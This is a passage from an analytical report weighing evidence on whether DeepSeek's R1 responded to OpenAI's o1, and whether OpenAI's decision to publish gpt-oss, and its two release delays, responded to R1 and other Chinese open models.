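DeepSeek disclosed enough about its computing that the feasibility test requires fewer guesses than it does for gpt-oss. The figures for V3 come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024, which Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* summarises. The figures for R1 come from the later, expanded version of the R1 paper. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 chip, for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls.

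| Work | H800 chips | GPU-hours | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of V3's training | 2,048 | 2,788,000 | 56.7 |
| R1-Zero | 512 | 101,000 | 8.2 |
| Creating data for R1 | 512 (assumed) | 5,000 | 0.4 |
| R1 | 512 | 41,000 | 3.3 |

The total is a little under 69 days. DeepSeek could have started V3 on the day OpenAI previewed o1, trained R1 on top of V3, and still had two months left for everything else. But R1 could be a response to o1 even if V3 was already underway, because V3 is a general-purpose model that DeepSeek would have wanted anyway. Only the steps in the last three rows, which take about 12 days, have to come after o1 for R1 to be a response.

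R1-Lite-Preview is a tighter test because DeepSeek had it running 69 days after o1's preview. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, it used a smaller base model than DeepSeek's main chat model of the time. R1-Zero's whole training run took just over eight days on a model with 671 billion weights, so the same method on a smaller model would fit easily into 69 days, even after some failed attempts. A team that also had to invent the method would have found that timeline much harder to meet.

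These figures leave out failed runs, the pilot and earlier research, so the project took longer than 12 days. The hardware is also uncertain. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that a Chinese company using banned H100s would have every reason to hide it, and cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent had access to about 50,000 chips of that generation. If that estimate is right, DeepSeek could have done the work faster than the table suggests, which would make a response to o1 more feasible.

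DeepSeek released R1 only 26 days after V3, but it developed the two models together and had started work on R1 well before V3's release. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distillation from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that V3 was trained partly on the output of an R1 model. Some version of R1 therefore existed before V3 was finished. The published R1 in turn reused part of V3's fine-tuning data, and its developers used V3 to clean up examples of reasoning for it.

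### Why DeepSeek published the weights

DeepSeek was already releasing its models' weights before o1 appeared in September 2024, which is evidence against R1's openness being a response to o1. It published the weights of V2 in May 2024 and of V2.5 in early September, days before o1's preview. V2's low price started a price war in which ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba cut their prices. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* mentioned DeepSeek's record of strong open models in November, when the company promised that open-source versions of its new reasoning model were "coming soon".

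That promise came 61 days before R1. In the grading used earlier for prior plans, it counts as a named model without a date, and *Reasoning Revealed* noted that DeepSeek had not announced licensing terms either. The promise makes it very unlikely that DeepSeek decided to publish because of anything that happened in December or January, including OpenAI's preview of o3 on 20 December. It can't rule out a response to o1, because it came ten weeks after o1's preview, but the earlier releases make such a response implausible.

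DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also explained his reasons for openness before o1 was released. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China* reports that he stressed openness and innovation without immediate profit in two long interviews with the Chinese business publication 36Kr. The first was in May 2023. ChinaTalk dates the second to November 2024, after o1, but that is when an English translation came out, and the Chinese original had appeared in July. In the July interview, Liang argued that keeping a model closed gives a company only a temporary advantage when the technology is changing quickly, that publishing earns respect and helps attract talented people, and that DeepSeek would not become a closed company. He did mention OpenAI, as an example of a company whose secrecy would not stop others from catching up.

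Liang's interviews are better evidence than most because he gave them before R1 was released, and DeepSeek then did what he had said it would. DeepSeek could also afford to be open. It grew out of High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, and had no outside investors who might object to giving away its best product.

If DeepSeek had wanted to answer o1 by being open, it would almost certainly have published R1's weights. Given its record of open releases, though, the probability that it would have published them anyway was perhaps 95%. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 1.05, so R1's openness is almost no evidence of whether o1 influenced it.

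The licence is a slightly better candidate for a response to OpenAI. DeepSeek had released V3's weights under its own licence, which prohibited certain uses, and moved to the much simpler MIT licence for R1. It also published six smaller models trained on R1's output and explicitly allowed others to train models the same way, whereas OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to train competing models. DeepSeek may have wanted the contrast with OpenAI, or it may just have wanted more people to use R1.

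### The inauguration

Claims that R1's release date was deliberate appeared within days of its sudden fame. *'AI's Sputnik Moment'* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, said on 30 January that the timing "appears to be a calculated move" to shake confidence in American leadership. In a comment piece for The Independent, *DeepSeek has blown the AI competition wide open*, Sheffield wrote that the timing "cannot have been a coincidence", since America's technology leaders were lined up behind Trump that day. She attributed the plan to China's leadership. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* was less certain. He found it hard to believe the timing was accidental, but he also thought DeepSeek's staff were absorbed in their research.

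Lim (2025), in *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model*, reported a broader version of this claim for Fortune, in which analysts described a flurry of Chinese releases as "coordinated psyops to counter U.S. announcements from the past week". The main announcement was Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure, which Trump presented on 21 January, the day after R1 came out. R1 could therefore have countered it only if DeepSeek knew about it in advance. One of the two analysts Lim named, Ray Wang of Constellation Research, seemed mainly to doubt that DeepSeek's low-cost approach could lead to human-level AI. The other, Deepika Giri of the market research firm IDC, said it was hard to tell whether the companies had timed their releases for the Chinese New Year, but that China needed to reinforce its position. CSIS rejected a different "psyop" theory, that DeepSeek had faked its results,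 because American researchers had already reproduced some of them, but this is not evidence about the timing of the release.

These commentators' evidence is that R1 came out on inauguration day, and none of them produced a document, a leak or a source inside DeepSeek. The strength of that evidence depends on how many other days DeepSeek might have chosen. Chinese companies like to publish before Lunar New Year, which fell on 29 January. If DeepSeek began R1's 12 days of training only when V3 came out, it could have finished around 6 January. There were 16 weekdays from then until Monday 27 January, so the chance of releasing R1 on inauguration day by accident was about 6%.

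That is a small number, so people had some reason to find the date suspicious. Suppose a politically motivated DeepSeek would have chosen 20 January with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then about 13. Someone who had thought it 5% likely that a Chinese research company would schedule a launch around a US presidential inauguration should raise that to about 40%. But FDD's brief counted Trump's first week in office as the coincidence, so any of five weekdays would have qualified. With this wider range of dates, the ratio falls to about 3 and the probability to 14%. A release near 13 January, when the Biden administration announced its last export rules for AI chips, would also have looked politically timed.

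Other evidence counts against the political explanation. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, a US public holiday when the stock market was closed and the inauguration filled the news. It was a poor day to rattle investors, and they did not react strongly until the following Monday. Verdict, a business technology site, described the release as quiet at first and noted that the news took a few days to sink in. DeepSeek had also put V3's weights online on Christmas Day, which doesn't suggest that it plans launches around Western attention. Its phone app came out before R1, on 11 January, according to an investor quoted in *DeepSeek panic at the app store*. If a quiet launch like this one had a probability of 0.3 under the political explanation and 0.8 otherwise, the 40% becomes 20% and the 14% becomes 6%.

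Moonshot's paper on Kimi k1.5 appeared a few hours after DeepSeek's. The release of a second Chinese reasoning model on inauguration day is separate evidence of deliberate timing only if Moonshot chose its date independently. The Cognitive Revolution's host was reminded of OpenAI and Google trying to pre-empt each other's launches. Moonshot released its paper before the model was available, as one might expect from a company that had a finished paper and had just seen a rival publish. The other releases fit the holiday better than the inauguration. In Lim's list, MiniMax published about two weeks before 28 January, Tencent in inauguration week, and Alibaba on 27 January.

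The best evidence for a political release date is a meeting that these commentators did not mention. Also on 20 January, Liang attended a session in Beijing at which China's premier, Li Qiang, heard opinions on the government's annual work report. DeepSeek therefore had some official attention before it became famous abroad. It may have timed the launch for the premier, or the meeting may be a second coincidence. An invitation to comment on a report does not show that officials told DeepSeek when to release the model.

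DeepSeek could still have finished R1 early and held it back for the day. The paper's tests include programming problems published in January 2025, which suggests that the team was still evaluating the model that month. However, DeepSeek later revised the paper and could have updated the results then. The revised version also isn't entirely reliable on dates, since it describes 24 January as one week after the release, when it was four days.

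### How likely each claim is

The percentages below are rough judgements. The last column gives the evidence that would do most to change them.

| Claim | Judgement | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek took up reinforcement learning for mathematics because of o1 | Almost certainly false | None likely, since DeepSeekMath came first |
| o1 led DeepSeek to build a long-reasoning model when it did | Probably true, about 70% | A training log from before 12 September 2024 showing long answers already raising scores |
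| DeepSeek published R1's weights because of o1 | Very unlikely, below 5% | A plan from before September 2024 to keep its reasoning models closed |
| DeepSeek chose 20 January for its effect on the United States | Unlikely, between 5% and 20% | A finished R1 waiting on DeepSeek's servers in early January, or a message about the inauguration |

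## The decision to publish gpt-oss

When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI had not published a language model's weights in more than five years. Seventy days later, OpenAI announced that it would publish some. One common reading is that OpenAI had no serious intention of doing so until DeepSeek embarrassed it. Another is that OpenAI had wanted to publish weights for years and R1 made it a higher priority.

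Even if the idea of publishing weights was old, OpenAI may have been responding to competition, because R1 may have revived the idea. That depends on whether OpenAI would have published weights in 2025 if R1 had never appeared. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have answered that question publicly, so the answer has to be inferred from what its executives said before and after R1.

### OpenAI's position in 2024

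When the US government asked for comments on open-weight models in March 2024, OpenAI (2024) replied that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open releases and paid access. It listed brand, recruitment and attracting developers among other companies' reasons for publishing weights. It defended keeping OpenAI's flagship models behind an API, which had allowed the company to cut off state-backed hackers who were misusing them. It also argued that testing before an open release should cover the ways a malicious user might fine-tune the model, which is how OpenAI tested gpt-oss the following year. So ten months before R1, the company had already worked out part of its approach to releasing weights safely.

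The closest record before R1 is from 31 October 2024, when Altman, the product chief Kevin Weil and two colleagues took questions on Reddit. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), reports that they hoped to open-source more in the future but were focusing on APIs and services, which they saw as a better way to meet safety requirements. Altman made his "wrong side of history" remark exactly three months later, in another Reddit Q&A. It is rare to have such similar statements from before and after a rival's release, although this report has only a paraphrase of the October one.

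Older evidence includes Altman's 2022 email to the board and the May 2023 press report of an open model in preparation. In *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, Lambert recalls hearing of "substantial discussions" at OpenAI about open models when he moved to the Allen Institute for AI in autumn 2023. He wrote this down only after OpenAI's announcement in 2025, so it is weaker evidence than a document from the time, but he had no obvious reason to make OpenAI look less like an imitator. Good open models were not a shock either, since Altman was already predicting a close race between open and closed models in May 2023, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman signals shift in open source strategy and dwindling lead* points out.

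Each further sign that OpenAI was interested in open weights before R1 makes the idea of a release look older, but also makes it harder to believe that interest alone would have led to one in 2025.

### Eleven days after R1

Altman answered on 31 January 2025 that OpenAI was discussing releasing weights, in a reply that Willison reproduces in full. He said he personally thought the company had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was "not our current highest priority".

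The interest and the low priority were the same as in October. The new part was the admission that OpenAI had been wrong.

Altman's admission of fault adds less credibility than such admissions usually do, because he was addressing Reddit users who like open models, in a week when DeepSeek was winning praise for its openness. The rest of his answer is more convincing because it did not make OpenAI look better. An executive who only wanted goodwill would have had no reason to mention that his colleagues disagreed or that the work was not urgent.

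Weil answered the same question, writing that OpenAI was considering more open releases, but added "No final decisions yet though!", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"*. Together with Altman's answer, this is decent evidence that OpenAI had no firm plan to publish when R1 came out, although companies sometimes say this about things they have already decided. The claim that gpt-oss was a response to R1 therefore passes its hoop test, which would roughly double the odds in its favour on the illustrative figures used earlier.

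Neither man mentioned DeepSeek in those answers. Another user asked Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans for future models. He replied that R1 was very good and that OpenAI would have less of a lead than before, but he did not mention weights. Fortune ran the story under a headline about a new open-source strategy "after DeepSeek shock", and later coverage has mostly continued to link the two answers. If R1 had just changed Altman's mind about openness, he could easily have said so here. I think his not saying so is only weak evidence that it hadn't, because his answers were only a line or two long and the question was about future models in general.

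By the time Altman answered, R1 had already topped the app charts and triggered a sell-off in technology shares. He still ranked an open release below other work, which would be odd if those events had been enough to make one urgent. But a large company can take more than eleven days to reverse a policy, and OpenAI's priorities did change soon afterwards.

### From "no final decisions" to an announcement

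| Date in 2025 | Altman's statement | Days after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | An open release is under discussion but is not the top priority | 11 |
| About 10 February | At a summit in Paris, he reportedly says OpenAI is serious about open source | about 21 |
| 18 February | He asks followers which of two open models OpenAI should build | 29 |
| Mid-March | He agrees in an interview that OpenAI should make models freely available | about 55 |
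| 31 March | He announces an open-weight reasoning model | 70 |
| August | He tells reporters that Chinese open models "loomed large" in the decision | about 210 |

The Paris remark is the least certain entry. Turing Post attributes it to Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Turing Post published his account six months after the event.

The poll is easier to rely on because its text survives. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source* (2025), Altman asked whether "our next open source project" should be a fairly small model at the level of o3-mini that still needed GPUs, or the best possible model for a phone. So within 18 days of telling Reddit that an open release was only under discussion, he was publicly asking which model to release. OpenAI could still have dropped the idea without breaking a promise,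 but the poll suggests that discussion inside the company had moved from whether to release an open model to which one to release.

Neither option closely resembled R1, which has 671 billion weights and needs a server full of chips. A small model suits customers who want to run AI on their own hardware, whom OpenAI later said it was serving. A phone-sized model would have been a strange offer if the main aim had been to beat R1. But DeepSeek had published six smaller models alongside R1, and a free model at the level of o3-mini would compete with those quite directly. The o3-mini option was ahead when The Decoder reported on the poll with about 12 hours left, and gpt-oss turned out to be closer to that option than to the phone-sized one.

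In mid-March, Ben Thompson interviewed Altman for Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. OpenAI had just told the White House that it worried about companies building on DeepSeek's freely available models. Thompson asked whether the solution was for OpenAI to make its own models freely available. "Yeah, I think we should do that," Altman replied, and hinted heavily that an announcement was coming. No other public exchange before the announcement links DeepSeek so directly to the decision to publish. But it is weaker evidence than if Altman had raised the reason himself, because Thompson suggested it and Altman only agreed.

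Altman volunteered his view that DeepSeek's R1 had become so popular mainly because it was a frontier model people could use for free and because it showed its reasoning. He called it a wake-up call about hiding features from users, and said it had convinced him to rethink what OpenAI gave non-paying users. He did not list downloadable weights among the reasons for R1's success. That counts a little against the view that R1's openness was what alarmed him, though he was also trying not to reveal an unannounced product.

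The interview contains several reasons for publishing that don't depend on R1. Altman expected every model except the most advanced to become a commodity, and he said a site with a billion daily users would be worth more than the best model. He also thought that OpenAI had been too cautious and that AI would spread everywhere with or without OpenAI. Someone who believes all this has little to lose by giving away a second-tier model. R1 was a vivid example of the trend, but Altman could have reached the same conclusions from Llama and Qwen.

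When Altman announced the model on 31 March, he said that OpenAI had been thinking about it for a long time and that other priorities had come first, but "now it feels important to do", as Silicon UK's *OpenAI To Release Open-Weight AI Model* reports. This closely matches the old-idea reading. A company would also say this to avoid looking like a follower, but the records from 2022 to 2024 support Altman's account. He did not say why it felt important now.

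His colleagues supplied reasons, and each gave the one that mattered most to the people he dealt with. In the statement that Lambert quotes, Lightcap said OpenAI was publishing an open-weight model "primarily" because developers and its business and government customers had asked for one. Lehane wrote about prevailing over Chinese AI.

Goldman (2025) recalls in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* that OpenAI had previously defended staying closed partly by arguing that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own models. If a company can cite competition with China as a reason both to keep its weights private and to publish them, that reason does little to explain why it switched.

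In April, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Altman how shaken he had been by DeepSeek. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of AI*, Altman answered that open source had an important place and that OpenAI had held its first community session on the new model the night before. Search Engine Journal reports that he also described OpenAI as "late to act" on open source. This implies that OpenAI should have acted earlier, which again fits an idea it already had better than a new one.

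### "Loomed large"

The most direct statement came from Altman in August, after the release. He told CNBC and other reporters that without OpenAI's models, the world would have ended up "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He said this was a factor in the decision "for sure", and that it "loomed large" although it wasn't the only one. Newsio's *OpenAI's Altman warns the U.S. is underestimating China's next-gen AI threat* (2025) reprints the remarks.

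He spoke about two weeks after the launch and more than four months after the announcement, to an audience that included Washington. The White House had just called for American leadership in open models, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models* reported that OpenAI hoped to "curry favor" with the Trump administration as well as with developers. His explanation would have been useful whether or not it was true, but OpenAI didn't invent it for the occasion. Lehane had given much the same one in March, before the White House published its plan.

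The bigger problem is that Altman didn't name R1 when he referred to "Chinese open source models". CNBC's reporter added the reference to DeepSeek, and NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances* added Kimi K2 in its paraphrase. Moonshot released K2 in July, more than three months after OpenAI had announced its plan, so K2 can't have prompted the decision, though it may have made OpenAI less likely to back out. Alibaba's Qwen models fit Altman's description as well as R1 does. Axios (2025) adds a cause from outside China, reporting that Meta's retreat from open source had increased the worry about Chinese dominance.

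Altman also described what would have happened to the world without gpt-oss, but whether gpt-oss was a competitive response depends on what OpenAI would have done without R1.

Suppose he would have made the August statement with probability 0.6 if R1 was the deciding factor, 0.6 if Chinese open models mattered as a group but R1 alone did not, and 0.3 if they hardly mattered. The statement then doubles the odds of the first case relative to the third, but leaves the odds between the first and second unchanged. These numbers are guesses, but any plausible set would have the same weakness, because the statement fits R1 and its Chinese competitors equally well.

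### Did R1 create the decision?

Interconnected, a blog about technology in the United States and China, makes the most forceful case that OpenAI would not have released gpt-oss the way it did if DeepSeek had not released R1 the way it did. It cites three similarities between the releases: a permissive licence, fully visible reasoning, and some published tooling.

These similarities are weaker evidence of a competitive response than they seem. OpenAI used the same licence that Alibaba uses for Qwen, as the blog mentions, while DeepSeek used a different one. Visible reasoning comes almost automatically with an open-weight reasoning model, because the model runs on the user's own machine, where the developer can't hide its reasoning. The tooling was OpenAI's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and is needed to run the model. OpenAI would probably have made the same choices for any open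 reasoning model it wanted people to use.

Lambert's forecast supports this. Shortly after the March announcement, he predicted a reasoning model with about 30 billion weights under an MIT or Apache licence. He thought OpenAI would want good benchmark results, wide use and no competition with its own paid models. He listed Gemma 3, Qwen and Mistral as rivals. He was right that it would be a reasoning model and right about the licence, and he was not far off on the size of the smaller model. He did not need R1 to explain the release.

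Goldman reported at launch that, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had also used only publicly known architectural components in gpt-oss so that rivals could not learn how its best models worked. This removed much of the old objection that Chinese firms would copy its technology, but OpenAI could have done the same in 2023 as easily as in 2025.

Interconnected argues more convincingly that DeepSeek pushed OpenAI to be more open, which Llama had not done. Qwen's earlier models had not moved OpenAI to publish either. R1 is the only open model whose release was soon followed by a change in what OpenAI's leaders said in public. This is real evidence for the argument, even though they moved from mild interest to regret and then, over several weeks, to a project.

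The statements fit an old idea rising in priority much better than a new idea prompted by R1. They also place that rise between 31 January and the end of March, probably before 18 February. R1 was the most prominent concern among AI executives in those weeks, but not the only one, and customer demand explains the design of the models better than R1 does. Neither demand nor the other competing causes explain particularly well why Altman's tone changed in January, but together they might have produced a release by December.

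The computing time doesn't show whether OpenAI trained the models before or after R1. But Altman's statements suggest that the design was still undecided in February and March, so R1 could have influenced the choice of a reasoning model. Meta was the only rival he alluded to when discussing the licence. OpenAI mentioned China when explaining the release, and nothing Altman said relates to price.

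### The chance of a release without R1

Let *q*₀ be the probability, judged on 20 January 2025, that OpenAI would publish a language model's weights that year if R1 had not existed, and *q*₁ the probability given that it did. If R1 could only have made OpenAI more willing, the probability that the release depended on R1, given that it happened, is:

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) / *q*₁

Statisticians call this the probability of necessity. R1 might also have discouraged OpenAI from publishing, since the company suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' output and could have become more secretive. In that case the formula gives a minimum for the probability.

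Laplace's rule of succession gives a starting estimate for *q*₀. It puts the chance of something that has happened in *s* of the last *n* years at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). OpenAI published no language model's weights in the five years from 2020 to 2024, which gives 1/7, or 14%. Counting only 2023 and 2024, the full years after Altman's email to the board, gives 1/4, or 25%. Both estimates leave out what would have made 2025 unusual even without R1: customers wanted open models more than before, the new administration favoured them, and Alibaba was about to release stronger ones. A range of 25% to 45% seems reasonable.

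| Chance of a 2025 release without R1 (*q*₀) | Release depended on R1, if *q*₁ is 60% | Release depended on R1, if *q*₁ is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | 81% |
| 25% | 58% | 69% |
| 35% | 42% | 56% |
| 45% | 25% | 44% |
| 60% | 0% | 25% |

The higher value of *q*₁ seems closer to the truth, because OpenAI already liked the idea and R1 weakened most of the arguments against it. **The probability that OpenAI would not have published weights in 2025 without R1 is therefore between about 45% and 70%**. This range is a judgement. It implies that R1 was slightly more likely than not to have been necessary for publication that year, a much weaker conclusion than the "clearly" in much of the launch coverage.

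The broader claim, that OpenAI would not have published gpt-oss in 2025 without strong Chinese open models of any kind, deserves more confidence, perhaps 60% to 80%. Altman's August statement supports it directly, and it could be true even if R1 mattered no more than Qwen.

The estimate for R1 depends most on the assumption that other open models and customer demand alone would probably not have raised the project's priority before the end of 2025. Someone who thinks Alibaba's next few releases would have worried OpenAI just as much should put *q*₀ at 60% or more, in which case R1 was probably unnecessary. But it would be a mistake to remove R1 and leave every later Chinese model unchanged. Goldman notes that many of them followed R1's lead, so without it OpenAI might have had fewer good open reasoning models to worry about.

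The choice of period also matters. If OpenAI had a 35% chance of publishing in any given year without R1, it had about a 58% chance of doing so by the end of 2026. Even if R1 made a release within those two years 95% likely, the probability that R1 was necessary for OpenAI to publish in that period is only about 39%. Over the longer period, R1 seems to have affected when OpenAI published more than whether it did.

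## The date of gpt-oss and its two delays

OpenAI first planned to publish gpt-oss by the end of June 2025. It postponed the release twice, on 10 June and 11 July, and published the model on 5 August. Both postponements followed strong Chinese releases. DeepSeek published R1-0528, an improved version of R1, 13 days before the first postponement, and Moonshot published Kimi K2 on the day of the second. Several observers suspected that OpenAI was holding its model back until it could beat these rivals. If they were right, competition affected the date of gpt-oss whether or not R1 influenced the decision to publish.

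| Date in 2025 | Event | Days before gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | OpenAI announces an open-weight model | 127 |
| 28 May | DeepSeek publishes R1-0528 | 69 |
| 10 June | Altman postpones the release until later in the summer | 56 |
| 11 July | Moonshot publishes Kimi K2, and Altman postpones the release again | 25 |
| 17 July | OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent | 19 |
| 23 July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | 13 |
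| 25 July | Alibaba publishes a new Qwen3 reasoning model | 11 |
| 5 August | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | 0 |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | −2 |

### "Unexpected and quite amazing"

The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* gives the original target as the end of June, while *OpenAI's open model is delayed* (Zeff, 2025) gives it as early summer. Zeff quotes Altman's explanation for missing the target, which was that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and the model needed a bit longer.

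If that was the real reason, OpenAI presumably used the new result to train the model, so the weights changed. But the model card doesn't identify it, and according to Patel the architecture contained nothing new. OpenAI may have kept the result secret, since a training method is much harder to recover from published weights than an architecture is. It would still be odd to use a valuable secret in a model whose weights anyone can examine.

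Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* suggested that competition from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI might be the real cause of the delay. R1-0528 is the obvious candidate because it had come out 13 days earlier, which is long enough to test a rival's model and decide to keep training. OpenAI would probably have said that its model was getting better even if it was reacting to a rival, so Altman's statement is about equally likely under either explanation.

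The delay doesn't need a special explanation, though. Most of the products in Wu and colleagues' survey came out late, and their average delay was longer than the roughly five weeks by which gpt-oss missed the end of June. ASCII.jp notes that Altman had repeated his promise at the TED conference and before a US Senate committee, so dropping the model would have been embarrassing, but a delay of a few weeks did him very little harm. Even without R1-0528, OpenAI would have had perhaps a 15% chance of meeting its June target.

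### Three explanations for the July delay

By early July the model seemed almost ready. Warren (2025), in *OpenAI's open language model is imminent*, reported on 9 July that it could appear the following week. On 11 July Altman confirmed that this had been the plan and called it off. OpenAI needed "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", he wrote in the post that BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reproduces, and he didn't know how long that would take. (Some reports date the post to 12 July, because it was already Saturday in Asia.)

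Aidan Clark, a senior researcher at OpenAI, put it a little differently. "This one can't be deprecated," he wrote, meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later as it does with closed ones (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). He also called its capabilities phenomenal but said that the company's bar for an open model was high (TechCrunch, *OpenAI delays the release of its open model, again*), which could refer to quality as easily as to safety.

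The main explanations differ in what OpenAI should have been doing between 11 July and 5 August.

| Explanation | Changes to the weights | Changes to the tests | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | None, unless a test reveals a fault | New or repeated safety tests after 11 July | When the tests finish |
| Catching up in quality | More training, with clearly better scores | Capability comparisons with the new rivals, then safety tests repeated on the improved model | When the model beats its rivals |
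| Launch planning around GPT-5 | None | None | Close to GPT-5, even if the model is ready earlier |

OpenAI could have used the same delay for all three purposes, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. The test for each purpose is whether OpenAI would have launched in mid-July without it.

### Dating the safety tests

OpenAI gives no dates for its safety tests, but it names the rival models it used, and their release dates allow a rough reconstruction.

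SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested an adversarially fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b against R1-0528, which OpenAI calls the most capable open-weight baseline available at the time. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on the risks of the release, says that SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out. The comparison was therefore completed in the 44 days between the release of R1-0528 on 28 May and that of Kimi K2 on 11 July. SecureBio says it had access to OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 for only about a week, from 2 to 9 April 2026. If the gpt-oss assessment was similarly short, it could have taken place at almost any point in those 44 days.

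OpenAI's own testing lasted longer. Its researchers first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when those models came out.

OpenAI almost certainly used "Qwen 3 Thinking" to mean Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning-only model that Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Jul 2025)* dates to 25 July. Alibaba claimed state-of-the-art results for it among open reasoning models, as Willison (2025) noted that day in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*, so it was a natural choice for a comparison with the best open models. Alibaba's original Qwen3 models, published on 28 April, combined reasoning and ordinary replies, and they came out before R1-0528, so they can't have appeared after SecureBio finished. The only other candidate is a much smaller version from 30 July, which would put the testing even later.

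OpenAI was therefore still running biological-risk tests at some point in the last 11 days before launch, at least two weeks after saying it needed time for them. This is what we would expect if safety was the reason for the delay, but a company waiting for another reason might also have used the time to test an important new rival model. Assuming a 0.9 probability that OpenAI would run these tests if safety was the reason and 0.5 if it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 in favor of the safety explanation.

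Some smaller clues are too weak to narrow the dates further. An example prompt in the model card gives the current date as 28 June 2025, which suggests that someone was writing documentation between the two postponements, unless they made the date up. Wallace and colleagues' reference list includes web pages they accessed on 16 May and 1 August. The later date is consistent with them still editing the paper four days before launch.

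### The outside review

The outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR, and OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22. METR's account (2025) gives the order of events but no dates. OpenAI first showed the reviewers preliminary results from o4-mini, an existing closed model that it had fine-tuned in the same way. It then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of their advice.

This order suggests that the review began before the July delay. SecureBio had tested a fine-tuned gpt-oss before 11 July. If OpenAI made its first such model only after hearing from the reviewers, they must have given their recommendations before SecureBio's test. But OpenAI might have given SecureBio an early version and repeated the fine-tuning afterwards.

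OpenAI also told the reviewers to suggest only changes that it could make within 14 business days. Fourteen business days starting on Monday 23 June would have ended on 11 July, just before the planned launch week. Starting on 14 July, they would have ended on 31 July, just before the actual launch. The limit therefore fits either a June review, whose recommendations OpenAI was meant to implement in time for the original launch, or a July review that helped cause the delay.

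The changes were substantial. The new evaluation, TroubleshootingBench, tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures that are not available online. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used, and each wrote three questions about errors in them. Other experts checked the questions, OpenAI selected 52 procedures, and another 12 experts took the test to provide a human baseline. This work could easily have taken several weeks.

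So OpenAI did expand its safety tests before releasing gpt-oss. The safety explanation would be much weaker if OpenAI had changed nothing after saying it needed more tests. But the recommendations are undated, and OpenAI might have finished most of this work by 11 July, so they can't show that it caused the July delay. The 11 changes also don't show that the tests were good enough. METR reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

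METR might have said more, but it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its account before publication. METR kept its conclusions but, at OpenAI's request, removed a passage about OpenAI's risk thresholds that referred to differences between an early draft of the risk paper and the published version. Comparing dated drafts in full would be one of the best ways to find out which tests OpenAI added after 11 July.

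### Whether the model improved during the delay

Wallace and colleagues ran their evaluations on a copy of the model saved shortly before training ended, while the model card reports results for the release version. The weights therefore changed after OpenAI picked a version for its main risk tests. But Wallace and colleagues describe the two versions' capabilities as similar, which counts against a large improvement.

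The strength of this evidence depends on the date of the checkpoint. The paper describes all its evaluations as using that checkpoint, including SecureBio's, which ended before 11 July. If SecureBio's fine-tuned model came from the same checkpoint, gpt-oss was already about as capable before the July delay as it was at release. OpenAI could then have spent the 25 days fixing a fault or adjusting the model's refusals, but it did not make the model much more capable. If SecureBio used an earlier version, this argument fails.

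The press reports don't show an improvement either. On 9 July, Warren's sources described the model as "similar to o3 mini" (reprinted by OODA Loop). The larger gpt-oss model came close to the stronger o4-mini on several benchmarks, but the sources' description was too loose for this difference to establish progress. On a knowledge test in 14 languages, for instance, the released model scored 81.3% and o3-mini 80.7%. OpenAI had also been demonstrating the model to developers for months, so some of the sources may have seen an older version.

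One rumour implies that OpenAI might have changed the weights, though not because of a rival. In a 13 July post quoted by Gizmodo, the AI entrepreneur Yuchen Jin wrote that he had heard OpenAI had found "a big issue just before release", but said he couldn't reveal the details. A fault found that late would explain the abrupt cancellation and Altman's uncertainty about the new date, and repairing it might have required more training. But Jin's account was second-hand, and he didn't say whether the issue concerned safety.

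### Kimi K2 and the other July releases

About two hours after martinald (2025) posted *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model* on the forum Hacker News, another user raised the suspicion about Kimi K2, wondering whether the timing was a coincidence and arguing that OpenAI couldn't risk releasing a middling open model. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, likewise presented the delay as a sign that keeping pace with Chinese developers was hard. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post.

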